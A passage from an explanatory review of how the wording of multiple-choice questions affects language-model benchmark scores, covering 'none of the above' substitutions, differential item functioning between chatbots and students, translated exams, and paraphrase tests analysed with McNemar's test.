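The students' results suggest that the change does more than remove a clue. A student who knows that spironolactone raises potassium can answer the original potassium question without knowing anything about the other drugs. If "None of the above" replaces spironolactone, the student has to reject all three remaining drugs. As with "except" items, a student who reads the question correctly can still lose points. With 90% accuracy on each drug, the student would get the whole question right only 0.9³ = 73% of the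 time.

Replacing the correct answer can also make a question ambiguous. Tam and colleagues give the example of a question on the stage at which an unborn animal has the basic structure of its kind. The correct answer is "a fetus", but without it, "an embryo" looks close enough to be the best answer. They used a model to screen out such questions, but its judgements matched human ones only 72.4% of the time. Sánchez Salido and colleagues removed questions that already had an option such as "All of the above", which wouldn't catch this kind of ambiguity.

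The differences between subjects are consistent with the task being harder. Tam and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 18% in college mathematics and by 66% in business ethics. In mathematics, a model can calculate the answer and find that it is missing from the list, but in ethics it has to decide whether the best remaining option is good enough.

Models are also less likely to choose "none of the above" when the wrong options are plausible. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), models chose it in 93% to 100% of lists where the other options were all unrelated to the question. When the lists contained the questions' own wrong options, the rate was 79% to 88% on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and 7% to 37% on cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

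Other results suggest that the phrase itself has an effect. GPT-3.5 chose the correct answer only 9% of the time on the altered MMLU, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must have avoided the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models learn in training that this option is rarely correct. The exact words also matter. GPT-4o mini scored 47.6% with "None of the above" and 37.6% with "Answer not found", while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 32.3% and 13.4%. Because the task is the same in both versions, these differences are better evidence of a wording effect than the large drops are, although "Answer not found" could look like an error message.

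Training can change how often a model chooses "None of the above". Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions with this option, and its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when the option was correct but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong. Part of the improvement therefore came from the model choosing the option more often, whether or not it was correct.

Newer models are much better at recognizing when none of the listed answers is correct. In a test by Eltahir and colleagues on QuALITY, "none of these" was the correct answer to two of every five questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered only 10% of these questions incorrectly, compared with 56% for Gemma 3 12B. Gemini also wrongly chose "none of these" on 18% of the other questions.

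### Altered Polish medical exams

Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, applied several such changes to real exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists. They compared 21 models' accuracy on the altered questions with their accuracy on the originals.

- **Multiple statements:** The original question lists numbered statements and offers combinations such as "1 and 3" as options. In the altered version, the model has to name every correct statement itself.
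- **Multiple answers:** The researchers removed options such as "answers C and D are correct", so the model has to select both C and D.
- **No correct answer:** An option stating that none of the answers is correct replaces the original key.

The table shows accuracy before and after each change on the Polish version of the final exam for medical graduates.

| Model | Multiple statements | Multiple answers | No correct answer |
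|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 84.0% → 62.8% | 82.5% → 55.3% | 88.3% → 52.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.7% → 50.5% | 71.5% → 56.5% | 78.4% → 12.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.4% → 43.4% | 61.8% → 20.3% | 74.5% → 9.9% |
| MediPhi | 31.8% → 10.0% | 47.2% → 18.3% | 33.5% → 61.0% |

Qwen3.5-122B, the best model overall, lost an average of 28 points across the three changes on the exams in English and 31 on those in Polish. Lasik and colleagues conclude that ordinary multiple-choice scores don't reliably reflect medical competence.

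But the changes also make the questions harder. With four statements, the original question offers only five of the 16 possible combinations. A doctor who is sure that statement 1 is true and statement 4 is false may be able to rule out every option but one without judging statements 2 and 3. In the altered version, the doctor has to judge all four, and a single mistake loses the point. That may be a better test of medical knowledge, but the drop in accuracy doesn't show how much of the original score came from clues. The models also had to answer without written reasoning, and the researchers didn't test leading commercial models such as Claude or GPT-5.

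A further problem with the version that has no correct answer is that a model could score 100% by always choosing "none", without knowing any medicine. The accuracy of MediPhi, a small medical model, nearly doubled on this version, from 33.5% to 61.0%, which Lasik and colleagues attribute to a tendency to choose "none" on the Polish exams. Raman and colleagues avoided this problem in their test by making "none" correct in only one of every k questions, where k is the number of options, so that always choosing it scores no better than guessing.

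## Statistical tests that separate wording from difficulty

Researchers working with existing exam questions have to use statistics to separate the effect of wording from that of difficulty. The simplest method is to include both in one regression.

### Adjusting for human difficulty

This regression predicts whether a model answers an item correctly from a wording feature and from the item's difficulty index among people:

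ln(odds of a right answer) = β₀ + β₁ × negative + β₂ × difficulty index

Kaewboonlert and colleagues fitted a longer version of this statistical model to the Thai medical exam. Because the wording also changes the difficulty index, β₁ leaves out part of any loss of accuracy that people and language models share.

Suppose "except" lowers students' accuracy on an item from 80% to 74% and a model's from 90% to 84%. The model loses 6 points, but the regression compares the "except" item with positive items that 74% of students get right. Those items test slightly harder facts, and the model scores 87% on them, so the regression estimates a loss of only 3 points and an odds ratio of 0.78 instead of 0.58.

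The adjustment can even make a word that has no effect look helpful. If "except" had no effect on the model, the model would score 90% on the negative item and 87% on positive items with the same index, an odds ratio of 1.35 in favour of "except". To avoid both errors, researchers would have to adjust for what the item demands, for example by using an expert's count of the facts and steps needed to answer it, or the difficulty index of a positive version of the same item.

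Leaving a variable out of a regression can also bias the estimated effect of wording. For example, an exam might have 100 pharmacology items, 40 of them negatively worded, and 100 anatomy items, 10 of them negatively worded. If a model answers 70% of the pharmacology items and 90% of the anatomy items correctly regardless of wording, its accuracy is 37/50 = 74% on negative items and 123/150 = 82% on positive ones. The 8-point gap comes entirely from the topic. Adding topic to the regression removes the gap, but adding the difficulty index doesn't if students find the two topics equally hard.

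The regression should include whatever influenced the examiner's choice of wording, such as topic, school year and question format, and leave out anything the wording affects. This is difficult in practice because topic labels are coarse. "Pharmacology", for example, covers both famous and obscure drugs. With finer labels, few topics would have enough negatively worded questions for a comparison.

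### Differential item functioning

Testing specialists have a more refined way to compare two groups of examinees, which is to look for differential item functioning (DIF). An item shows DIF if equally able members of the two groups have different chances of answering it correctly. Examiners normally use the method to find items that are unfair to women, ethnic minorities or people taking the exam in a second language. To study wording, a researcher can treat people as the reference group and language models as the focal group.

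For the "except" form of the potassium item, the procedure would be:

1. Count how many of the other items on the exam each person and each model answered correctly. This rest score stands in for ability.
2. Sort the people and models into bands with similar rest scores.
3. Compare people's and models' odds of answering the "except" item correctly within each band.
4. Combine the bands into one odds ratio.

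Here are invented results for 300 people and 100 models:

| Rest score | People right | People wrong | Models right | Models wrong | Odds ratio, people to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 50 | 3 | 7 | 2.33 |
| Middle | 70 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 2.33 |
| High | 90 | 10 | 56 | 14 | 2.25 |
| All | 210 | 90 | 69 | 31 | 1.05 |

Within every band, the models did 10 to 20 percentage points worse than people on this item. The item seems equally hard for both when the bands are combined, with 70% of the people and 69% of the models answering correctly, because most of the models are in the high band, where they should do well.

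The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the bands. If A and B are the numbers of people who were right and wrong in a band, C and D the same numbers for models, and N the total, the combined odds ratio is

α = Σ(A × D/N) / Σ(B × C/N) = (3.18 + 5.83 + 7.41)/(1.36 + 2.50 + 3.29) = 2.29

An α above 1 means that the item favours people. Testing companies usually report the result as −2.35 × ln(α), which here gives −1.95 (Maeda and Lu, 2025, *Finding Words Associated with DIF*). On this scale, values between −1 and 1 count as negligible, and a value beyond 1.5 in either direction counts as large if it is also significantly beyond 1. The 95% confidence interval here runs from −3.34 to −0.56, which includes −1, so even with 100 models the item would count only as intermediate.

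Logistic regression can do the same job without bands:

ln(odds of a right answer) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G)

R is the rest score, and G is 0 for a person and 1 for a model. If β₂ differs from zero and β₃ doesn't, the odds of a correct answer differ between the groups by the same factor at every level of ability. This is uniform DIF. For the table above, β₂ would be about −0.83. If β₃ also differs from zero, the gap depends on ability. With β₂ = −2 and β₃ = 0.1, a model's odds would be 0.37 times a person's at a rest score of 10, equal at 20, and 2.7 times as high at 30. The Mantel-Haenszel method can miss such an item because the opposite differences at low and high scores cancel out.

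### What DIF says about wording

DIF indicates that an item measures something besides the ability that the rest of the exam measures. Examiners have to judge separately whether that is a fault. *Checking Equity* (Martinková, Drabinová and colleagues, 2017) describes a question about childhood illnesses in a Czech medical entrance exam. Women did better on it than equally able men, probably because women spend more time with children. The examiners kept the question because doctors need to know about childhood illnesses.

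Statistics and expert judgement can also pick out different items. In a science test for American fifth graders, also described by Martinková and colleagues, experts suspected one of 78 items of favouring girls. The statistical test did not flag that item but found DIF in nine others. Interviews can help find the cause. In another science test, researchers interviewed children about the content of six suspect items. On five, children from poor families and children still learning English were more likely to choose a wrong answer even when they had shown in the interview that they understood the science. Asking a model separately about each drug in the potassium item similarly tests its knowledge apart from the item's wording.

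Topic is also a problem here. Maeda and Lu trained a language model to predict DIF between groups of American school students from the text of about 42,000 English and mathematics items. The text explained between 4% and 32% of the variation in DIF, depending on the pair of groups. Many of the words used in the predictions marked small sub-topics that the tests were meant to cover, which Maeda and Lu suggest is why reviewers so often find no fault in the items.

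Like the regression with human difficulty, DIF shows only how models differ from people. If "except" lowers both groups' accuracy equally, the item shows no DIF. The method also can't detect a loss that affects the whole exam. If every item were negatively worded and models lost 10 points on each, their rest scores would fall too, and the researcher would be comparing them with weaker test takers.

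### Six chatbots and two exams

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, applied both methods to people and chatbots. To their knowledge, this was the first DIF analysis of chatbot exam data. They used a 22-item multiple-choice chemistry test, taken by 931 high-school students, and the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam, taken by more than 4,800 people. Both exams contained figures and formulas.

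The chatbots were GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5. Each received the whole exam as a PDF and returned a list of final answers. The researchers ran each chatbot 20 times in separate sessions and treated each of the 120 answer lists as a separate examinee. They then reduced the larger, human group to ten people per chatbot run.

The regression flagged ten items on each exam. An item needed a p-value below 0.05 and a sufficiently large improvement in how well the regression fitted when it included the group. Here are the ten chemistry items, with the researchers' raw scores and the group that each method found to have the advantage:

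| Item | Students | Chatbots | Regression | Mantel-Haenszel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.1% | 80.2% | Students | Chatbots |
| 6 | 91.8% | 47.9% | Students | Chatbots |
| 7 | 96.8% | 66.7% | Students | Chatbots |
| 12 | 56.3% | 86.5% | Chatbots | Students |
| 14 | 82.7% | 45.8% | Students | Chatbots |
| 15 | 78.3% | 36.5% | Students | Chatbots |
| 16 | 42.9% | 91.7% | Chatbots | Students |
| 17 | 48.4% | 97.9% | Chatbots | Students |
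| 19 | 37.4% | 80.2% | Chatbots | Students |
| 22 | 65.8% | 24.0% | Students | Chatbots |

Two chemistry experts reviewed the flagged items. The four that favoured chatbots test formal rules, such as conserving mass and assigning oxidation states, and some have distractors based on common misconceptions. Items 6 and 7 require the examinee to interpret diagrams of particles in a solution.

The experts attributed the chatbots' errors on items 14 and 15 partly to subtle wording. In item 14, the examinee has to apply the statement "the volume of 1 mole of gas is 25 liters" only to the gases in the reaction. Item 15 mentions that the volumes were measured under the same conditions, which implies that they are proportional to the amounts of gas.

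This is weak evidence of a wording effect. Understanding what "the same conditions" implies takes knowledge of chemistry, which the test is probably meant to measure. Item 14 also requires a multi-step calculation, and an error there can carry over into item 15. The experts knew which group each item favoured before they looked for reasons, and they didn't review the unflagged items. If equally subtle wording occurs in items on which chatbots did as well as students, it can't explain the difference. Zeinfeld and colleagues also don't report scores for each chatbot, so the errors on items 14 and 15 may come mostly from the three older ones.

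### Why the two methods disagree

The Mantel-Haenszel method flagged 17 chemistry items and 29 entrance-exam items, including all 20 that the regression had flagged. On all 20, the two methods disagreed about which group had the advantage. Lower precision in one method would not explain this, because the two would then agree on at least some items.

The raw scores agree with the regression. Chatbots scored higher than students on all four chemistry items that the regression found to favour them, and lower on the other six. On all 17 chemistry items that the Mantel-Haenszel method flagged, the direction it gave is the opposite of the raw difference. Matching by ability can reverse a raw difference when one group is much stronger, but the two groups had similar averages over the 22 items, 71% for students and 76% for chatbots. It is hard to see how matching them could turn a 44-point deficit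 on item 6 into an advantage.

A swapped label would explain all of this. The researchers used a function in the statistical software R that takes the name of the focal group from the user, according to R Documentation's *Mantel-Haenszel DIF method*. If someone entered people instead of chatbots, every odds ratio would be inverted and every direction would flip, but the same items would be flagged. Only the researchers' code could confirm this. Until then, the published Mantel-Haenszel directions are not safe to rely on. Zeinfeld and colleagues' claim that matching reveals a hidden advantage for chatbots on items 6 and 7 depends on those directions.

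They attributed the disagreement to statistical noise and ran a placebo test. They replaced the chatbots with randomly chosen people 50 times per exam and repeated the analysis each time, so any flagged item was a false alarm. They concluded that the Mantel-Haenszel method was noisy and the regression much more stable. But their counts for Mantel-Haenszel add up to 67 false alarms in 2,000 tests on the entrance exam (3.4%) and 28 in 1,100 on the chemistry test (2.5%), both below the 5% that a threshold of p < 0.05 allows. The regression had no false alarms on the entrance exam but had between 31 and 40 on the chemistry test, where it was no better than Mantel-Haenszel.

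Most of the regression's false alarms were on items 5, 9 and 10. Success on these items barely correlated with the score on the rest of the test (0.11, 0.08 and 0.04), so that score is a poor basis for matching examinees on them. The researchers therefore recommend using the regression only for items with a correlation of at least 0.20. The placebo test can't detect whether the regression swaps the label for which group has the advantage, because neither group of people in that test has a real one.

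### Whether chatbots can count as examinees

A chatbot tends to give the same answer each time it sees a question, so twenty runs of one chatbot are not like twenty students. *Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics* (2023) reports that the total scores of an early version of ChatGPT varied much less from run to run than students' scores do from person to person, and that it got an unusually large share of the items right either almost every time or almost never.

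Correlation between runs of the same chatbot can greatly reduce the effective sample size. If each chatbot has m runs with a correlation of ρ, then n runs in total are equivalent to about n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent examinees. With 120 runs, 20 per chatbot and a correlation of 0.8, that is 120/16.2, or about seven. The chatbots' 36.5% on item 15 could mainly reflect two of the six usually getting it right. The placebo test does not detect this problem because it replaced the chatbots with people who were independent of each other. A better placebo would copy the answers of six people 20 times each, with a few random changes.

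Using many different models is an improvement. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an analysis of a safety benchmark, counts each model once and tests for differential item functioning (DIF) between 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, and between 48 closed models and 33 open ones. Models from the same company share much of their training, so they still aren't fully independent.

Earlier exposure to the exam could also produce DIF. Zeinfeld and colleagues warn that the newer chatbots may have seen some questions in training, which would make those items seem to favour chatbots. Memorised answers would also raise a chatbot's rest score, so the researcher would compare it with stronger students, and the chatbot would seem to do badly on questions it hadn't seen. An unfamiliar item with ordinary wording could then look as if its wording confuses chatbots.

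All of these methods also assume that one number can describe the ability of both groups. A chatbot that knows chemistry well but reads diagrams badly may have the same rest score as an average student. It will do better than that student on the text items and worse on the diagram items, so both kinds of item will show DIF.

A single scale may not fit both people and chatbots. *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (Strugatski and Alexandron, 2024) proposes using item response theory to detect students who cheat with AI on multiple-choice exams. This can work only if chatbots' patterns of right and wrong answers differ from those of people with similar scores, and matching by score is least reliable when the patterns differ in this way.

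### The same questions in other languages

Researchers can avoid comparing models with people by giving the same models two versions of an exam. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) did this in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* with translations, which change every word of a question but are meant to keep the task the same. They tested 102 open models on MGSM, a set of 250 school arithmetic problems in 11 languages. They also tested 103 open models on 400 questions in seven languages from Global MMLU, a translated version of MMLU.

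A model that knows little Swahili does worse on the whole exam in Swahili, so the researchers had to separate this general loss from changes in particular items. They estimated each item's difficulty b separately in each language, using an item response formula without the discrimination parameter. As anchors, they used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages, and they shifted each language's scale until the anchors matched their English values. An item whose b still differed significantly after this shift showed differential item functioning (DIF).

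On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM items and 31.8% of the tested MMLU items differed significantly from their English versions. The MMLU figures ranged from 21% for Spanish to 69% for Swahili. The mean change in b over all tested items, significant or not, was 1.14 on MGSM and 1.50 on MMLU. A change of 1.14 moves a 50% chance of a right answer to 76% or 24%, depending on the direction of the change.

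The percentages exclude the anchors, which the researchers chose because they were stable. If no anchors changed, the share for all 250 MGSM items would be about 36%. The significance tests also treat the models as independent, but many open models are variants of a few originals, so some items may have passed the threshold by chance.

The results by subject are inconsistent. Dhar and colleagues conclude that science questions keep their difficulty better in translation, because the ranking of items from easy to hard was more similar across languages in science and medicine than in other fields. But in the DIF test, science, technology and mathematics had the largest share of changed MMLU items (45.1%) and the humanities the smallest (23.5%).

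The study is good evidence that a model's chance of success on an item can depend on the language version, even after allowing for how well the model handles the language overall, but it doesn't show why. A mistranslated number would produce DIF, and so would a technical term that the models have rarely seen in Telugu, but only the second would be a wording effect. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to leading models, which are much larger.

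### Predicting difficulty from the text

Another approach is to ask how much of an item's difficulty its text can explain. The linear logistic test model, which the psychologist Gerhard Fischer introduced in 1973, does this within item response theory. It replaces the separate difficulty parameter of each item with a sum over the item's features:

b = η₀ + q₁η₁ + q₂η₂ + ...

Each q is the amount of a feature in the item, and each η is the difficulty that one unit of the feature adds. Suppose the starting value η₀ is −1.6, each reasoning step adds 0.5 and the word "except" adds 0.3. A two-step item then has a difficulty of −0.6 in positive form and −0.3 in "except" form. An examinee with an ability of 0 would answer the positive form correctly 65% of the time and the "except" form 57%.

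This model is useful because it estimates the effects of demand and wording together. But someone has to count the reasoning steps, and if "except" items tend to need steps that nobody counted, the estimated effect of "except" will include the difficulty of those steps. The model also assumes that the listed features fully explain an item's difficulty. This is rarely true of real items, so statisticians often add an error term for each one.

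Features computed from the text explain little of the variation in difficulty by themselves. *Are You Doubtful?* (Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim, 2024) predicted the difficulty index of questions from a biopsychology course, the US medical licensing exam and a collection of English reading tests. The program was trained on about 70% of each set and tested on the rest. The table shows the share of the variation explained, calculated from the prediction errors, relative to guessing the average difficulty for every item. A negative value means the prediction was worse than this guess.

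| Information used | Biopsychology | Medical exam | Reading tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 linguistic features and simple word vectors | 14% | −2% | −2% |
| Numerical summary of the full text | 19% | 3% | −1% |
| How sure language models were of the answer | 23% | 5% | 8% |
| Full text and models' certainty | 33% | 15% | 17% |

On the medical exam, the linguistic features did not help at all. In a 2024 competition on the same questions, the best program reduced the typical error only from 0.311 to about 0.299, so it explained less than 8% of the variation.

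Even these small shares overstate the role of wording, because the text of a question also reveals its topic. The words "visual" and "hippocampus" were among those that most influenced the predictions for the biopsychology course. The program also predicted that fill-the-gap questions would be easier, and the blank in these questions is closer to a feature of wording. On all three exams, the certainty of nine open language models was more informative than the text, which suggests that some of the same questions are hard for both people and models for reasons that the text features don't capture.

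Maeda (2024), in *Field-Testing Multiple-Choice Questions With AI Examinees*, got more accurate predictions for 466 English grammar questions by training 61 copies of a language model to answer like students of different abilities. The predicted and actual chances of a right answer correlated at 0.82. But the calculation includes both weak and strong students, and each copy's ability was set in advance, so part of the correlation reflects stronger students doing better. The wording of the options is also what grammar questions test.

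Poor predictions don't rule out a wording effect on a particular question. The medical exam follows strict rules that keep misleading and redundant information out of its questions, so these features hardly vary and can't explain much of the variation in difficulty. A rare feature such as "except" can't explain much either, as the low correlation for negation in Watson and colleagues' data showed. These studies also predict how people perform, so they provide little evidence about wording that confuses only models.

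## Rewriting the same question and the effect on a benchmark score

In a paraphrase test, researchers ask a model the same question in different words and compare the answers. Both versions test the same facts, so the researchers don't have to adjust for topic or for how hard the question is for people.

### How a paraphrase test works

The test usually has four steps:

1. Write one or more rewordings of each stem, often with a language model, and keep the options and their order.
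2. Check that each rewording has the same meaning and the same key.
3. Give the model both versions in separate prompts, with the same instructions and scoring.
4. Compare the results item by item.

For the potassium item, a rewording might be:

> A 70-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and heart failure has been prescribed the four drugs below. Which one is most likely to raise her blood potassium?

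A careless paraphrase might change the question to which drug is most likely to "affect" her blood potassium. The new question reads almost the same, but all four drugs now fit it. The second step has to catch such changes.

Evaluators also have to run both versions of the questions at about the same time, because companies can update a model without changing its name. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89.7% on a set of rule-checking problems in March and 98.5% in April. An evaluator who had asked the original questions in March and the reworded ones in April could have attributed the effect of the update to the new wording.

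### McNemar's test

Suppose a model answers 1,000 items in both versions:

| | Rewording right | Rewording wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 770 | 60 |
| Original wrong | 30 | 140 |

After the questions are reworded, the score falls 3 points, from 83% to 80%, but 90 of the 1,000 answers (9%) change between right and wrong. The drop in the score is smaller because 60 answers go from right to wrong while 30 go from wrong to right, a net loss of 30.

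McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the imbalance between losses and gains. It ignores the 910 items with the same result in both versions, since they don't favour either wording. If the wording made no difference, each of the 90 flips would be equally likely to go either way. With b losses and c gains, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c) = (60 − 30)²/(60 + 30) = 10

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 5% of the time, and a value of 10 or more about 0.2% of the time. Some papers, such as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it. This makes the test slightly stricter, and here it would give 29²/90 = 9.3.

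When there are few flips, researchers can calculate the exact probability instead. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example in which a new method solves eight problems that the old one failed and fails one that the old one solved. If each of these nine flips were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 20/512, or about 4%.

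The statistic measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. If the same 60 losses and 30 gains came from 10,000 items, the statistic would still be 10, but the score would have fallen by only 0.3 points.

### Asking the identical question twice

The new wording may not have caused all 90 flips, because a model can also change its answer when it is given exactly the same question again. Researchers therefore need to know how often answers flip without rewording.

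Yaneva, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment*, gave ChatGPT 377 sample questions from the US medical licensing exam three times in February and March 2023. It answered 76 of them (20%) correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. On each of these questions, one run differed from the other two, so two of the three possible pairs of runs disagreed. On average, two runs therefore disagreed on 76 × 2/3 = 51 questions, or 13%. If a model this inconsistent switched between right and wrong on 9% of the questions in a paraphrase test, the rewording might not have caused any of the changes.

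The total score changed much less, so a stable score is poor evidence that the individual answers are stable. ChatGPT answered 239, 238 and 250 questions correctly in the three runs (63% to 66%). In *Trialling a Large Language Model (ChatGPT) in General Practice*, another test of an early version, 113 of 674 answers changed between two runs, but the number of correct answers rose only from 404 to 407.

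Larger models tend to be more consistent when asked the same question repeatedly. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times and counted a model as consistent on a question if it gave the same answer at least nine times. Small models were typically consistent on 50% to 80% of the questions at a low randomness setting. Three models with roughly 50 to 80 billion parameters were consistent on 87% to 99%, depending on the model and the setting.

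A model's answers can vary between identical runs even when its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is zero and it should always choose the most probable token. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) found that accuracy varied by up to 15% between such runs. On 100 college mathematics questions, GPT-4o answered 88% correctly in at least one of ten runs but only 44% in all ten. The researchers suspect that the variation comes from the techniques companies use to process many requests efficiently. When they ran a small Llama model on their own computers without these techniques, its answers didn't vary.

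Averaging repeated answers to each version reduces this noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with 164 programming problems. An evaluator who compares two typical models problem by problem can detect a gap as small as about 8 points, or 2 to 4 points if they also average repeated answers. The same reasoning applies when comparing one model's scores on two wordings.

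Any rewording might change some of a model's answers, so a researcher who wants to attribute changes to a particular feature, such as the word "except", needs an ordinary paraphrase as a second baseline. *Compared to What?* (2026) tested how models respond to changes in the style of medical cases, such as more uncertain or colourful language. Fourteen of the effects were larger than the variation between repeated answers, but 12 of these were indistinguishable from the effect of an ordinary paraphrase.

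### Thirty-four models and six benchmarks

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger paraphrase test. The researchers had GPT-4o mini write five rewordings of each of almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions, then gave the original and reworded questions to 34 models. These ranged from Bloom-560m (about half a billion parameters) to Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini. The models had to reply with only an option number, and the researchers took the most probable token as the answer.

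| Benchmark | Content | Questions reworded | Mean accuracy on originals | Three or four different answers across the six versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 2,566 | 63% | 2.8% |
| HellaSwag | Everyday situations | 15,011 | 53% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 57 subjects | 18,955 | 53% | 3.7% |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 1,487 | 59% | 4.4% |
| RACE | Reading comprehension | 11,938 | 53% | 5.5% |
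| SciQ | Science | 2,996 | 71% | 1.7% |

On average, a model chose the same option in all six versions of a question for 70% to 85% of the questions. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored lower on the reworded questions than on the originals, five scored about the same and one scored higher. The pattern was similar on the other benchmarks.

These counts don't show how large the drops were. For each model, Lunardi and colleagues drew 1,000 random mixtures of wordings and checked whether the original score was above most of the resulting scores. With about 14,000 MMLU questions in each mixture, those scores would barely differ. If a model answered 15% of the questions correctly in half of their wordings, and each of the others correctly in all wordings or none, the standard deviation of the scores would be about 0.16 points, so a drop of half a point would be enough to count the model as doing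 worse.

Lunardi and colleagues show the drops for individual models mainly in plots, but their averages suggest a drop of roughly 5 points. Mean accuracy over all models was 54% on both the first and the fifth rewording, compared with about 59% for the published scores on the original questions, although the two averages may not cover exactly the same questions.

The ranking of the models hardly changed. Lunardi and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and −1 when they reverse every pair. It was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so at least 95% of pairs kept their order. But the models' average scores ranged from 24% to 87%, and a loss of 5 points can't reverse the order of two models that are 20 points apart. The result is less reassuring when comparing models with nearly equal scores.

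Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.51). Lunardi and colleagues don't have a full explanation, but their table of scores suggests a possible reason. Six of these models have almost identical accuracies on every benchmark, all between 22% and 27%, as one would expect if they always chose the same option number. Such a model would be perfectly consistent but usually wrong, and rewording the questions couldn't lower its score. Among larger models, the more accurate ones were also more consistent (correlation 0.79).

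None of the models was a reasoning model. Lunardi and colleagues briefly tried having models reason through a question five separate times and taking the most common answer. This typically raised accuracy by less than 3% and made the models about 7% less consistent.

### Two small models on ARC

*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) tested two models with about 7 billion parameters each on school science questions. Each model answered questions that the other had reworded, so neither could benefit from its own style of writing.

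| Model | Questions | Original | Reworded | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 300 from ARC-Easy | 90% | 84% | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 299 from ARC-Challenge | 89% | 83% | 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 300 from ARC-Easy | 84% | 74% | 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 299 from ARC-Challenge | 75% | 69% | 6 |

The second drop is 7 points because of rounding. Navarro Carranza doesn't report how many answers flipped in each direction, which McNemar's test requires. But a 6-point drop on 300 questions means that about 18 more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. That difference would be significant if fewer than about 84 answers flipped in total (18²/84 = 3.86), so chance is an unlikely explanation. Both paraphrase studies found drops of roughly 5 to 10 points, but in models that are weak by current standards.

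### Memorised wording

A model may do better on the original question because it saw that exact wording in training, rather than because the new wording is harder. In that case the original score is too high, and the score on the reworded questions is the better measure of what the model knows.

Lunardi and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing older benchmarks, which models are more likely to have seen, with newer ones. More models did worse on rewordings of the older benchmarks, but with only six benchmarks the correlation of −0.33 was not significant.

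In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) tested six models on 100 MMLU questions. GPT-4o wrote a paraphrase of each question and an indirect version that describes the main subject without naming it.

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Indirect version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
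| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 5.1 points on the paraphrases and 7.0 on the indirect versions, but GPT-4o gained 8.9 points on the paraphrases, which it had written. This gain could be chance, or GPT-4o may have made the questions clearer to itself. The indirect versions may also be harder than the original questions, because an examinee who reads "a diuretic that makes the kidneys retain potassium" has to work out which drug is meant.

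Reddy M and Karmakar attribute the losses to memorisation, but the evidence is mixed. Their main reason is that the largest losses were in law and ethics, which they describe as heavily contaminated. However, the web searches they use to support this were for questions from related subjects, such as accounting and philosophy. When they grouped all subjects into four categories, science and mathematics had the highest rate of questions found online, yet the losses in mathematics and biology were much smaller than in law and ethics.

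A stronger test would use questions written after the models' training ended. The models can't have memorised the wording of these questions, so memorisation wouldn't explain a drop in accuracy on paraphrases of them.

### Faulty paraphrases

A paraphrase that changes a question's meaning can lower a model's score even if the model reads perfectly. Suppose a model answers 90% of the original questions correctly but guesses among four options when a paraphrase is faulty. Its accuracy on the faulty questions would fall from 90% to 25%, a loss of 65 points. If 9% of the paraphrases were faulty, its total score would fall by 0.09 × 65 ≈ 5.9 points, which would account for almost all of the 6-point drop for Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Easy.

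Navarro Carranza used automatic checks to reject paraphrases that were too short or identical to the original, but manual inspection showed that some still added or left out information. When a paraphrase failed the checks three times, Navarro Carranza used the original question instead, which would make any real effect of rewording look smaller.

The instructions that Lunardi and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini may have caused some faults in its paraphrases. The researchers told it to avoid negations, but it is hard to remove the negation from a question such as "Which of these drugs does not raise potassium?" without changing the answer. They also told it to complete sentence fragments naturally. In HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the best continuation of a text, the paraphrase could then supply its own continuation.

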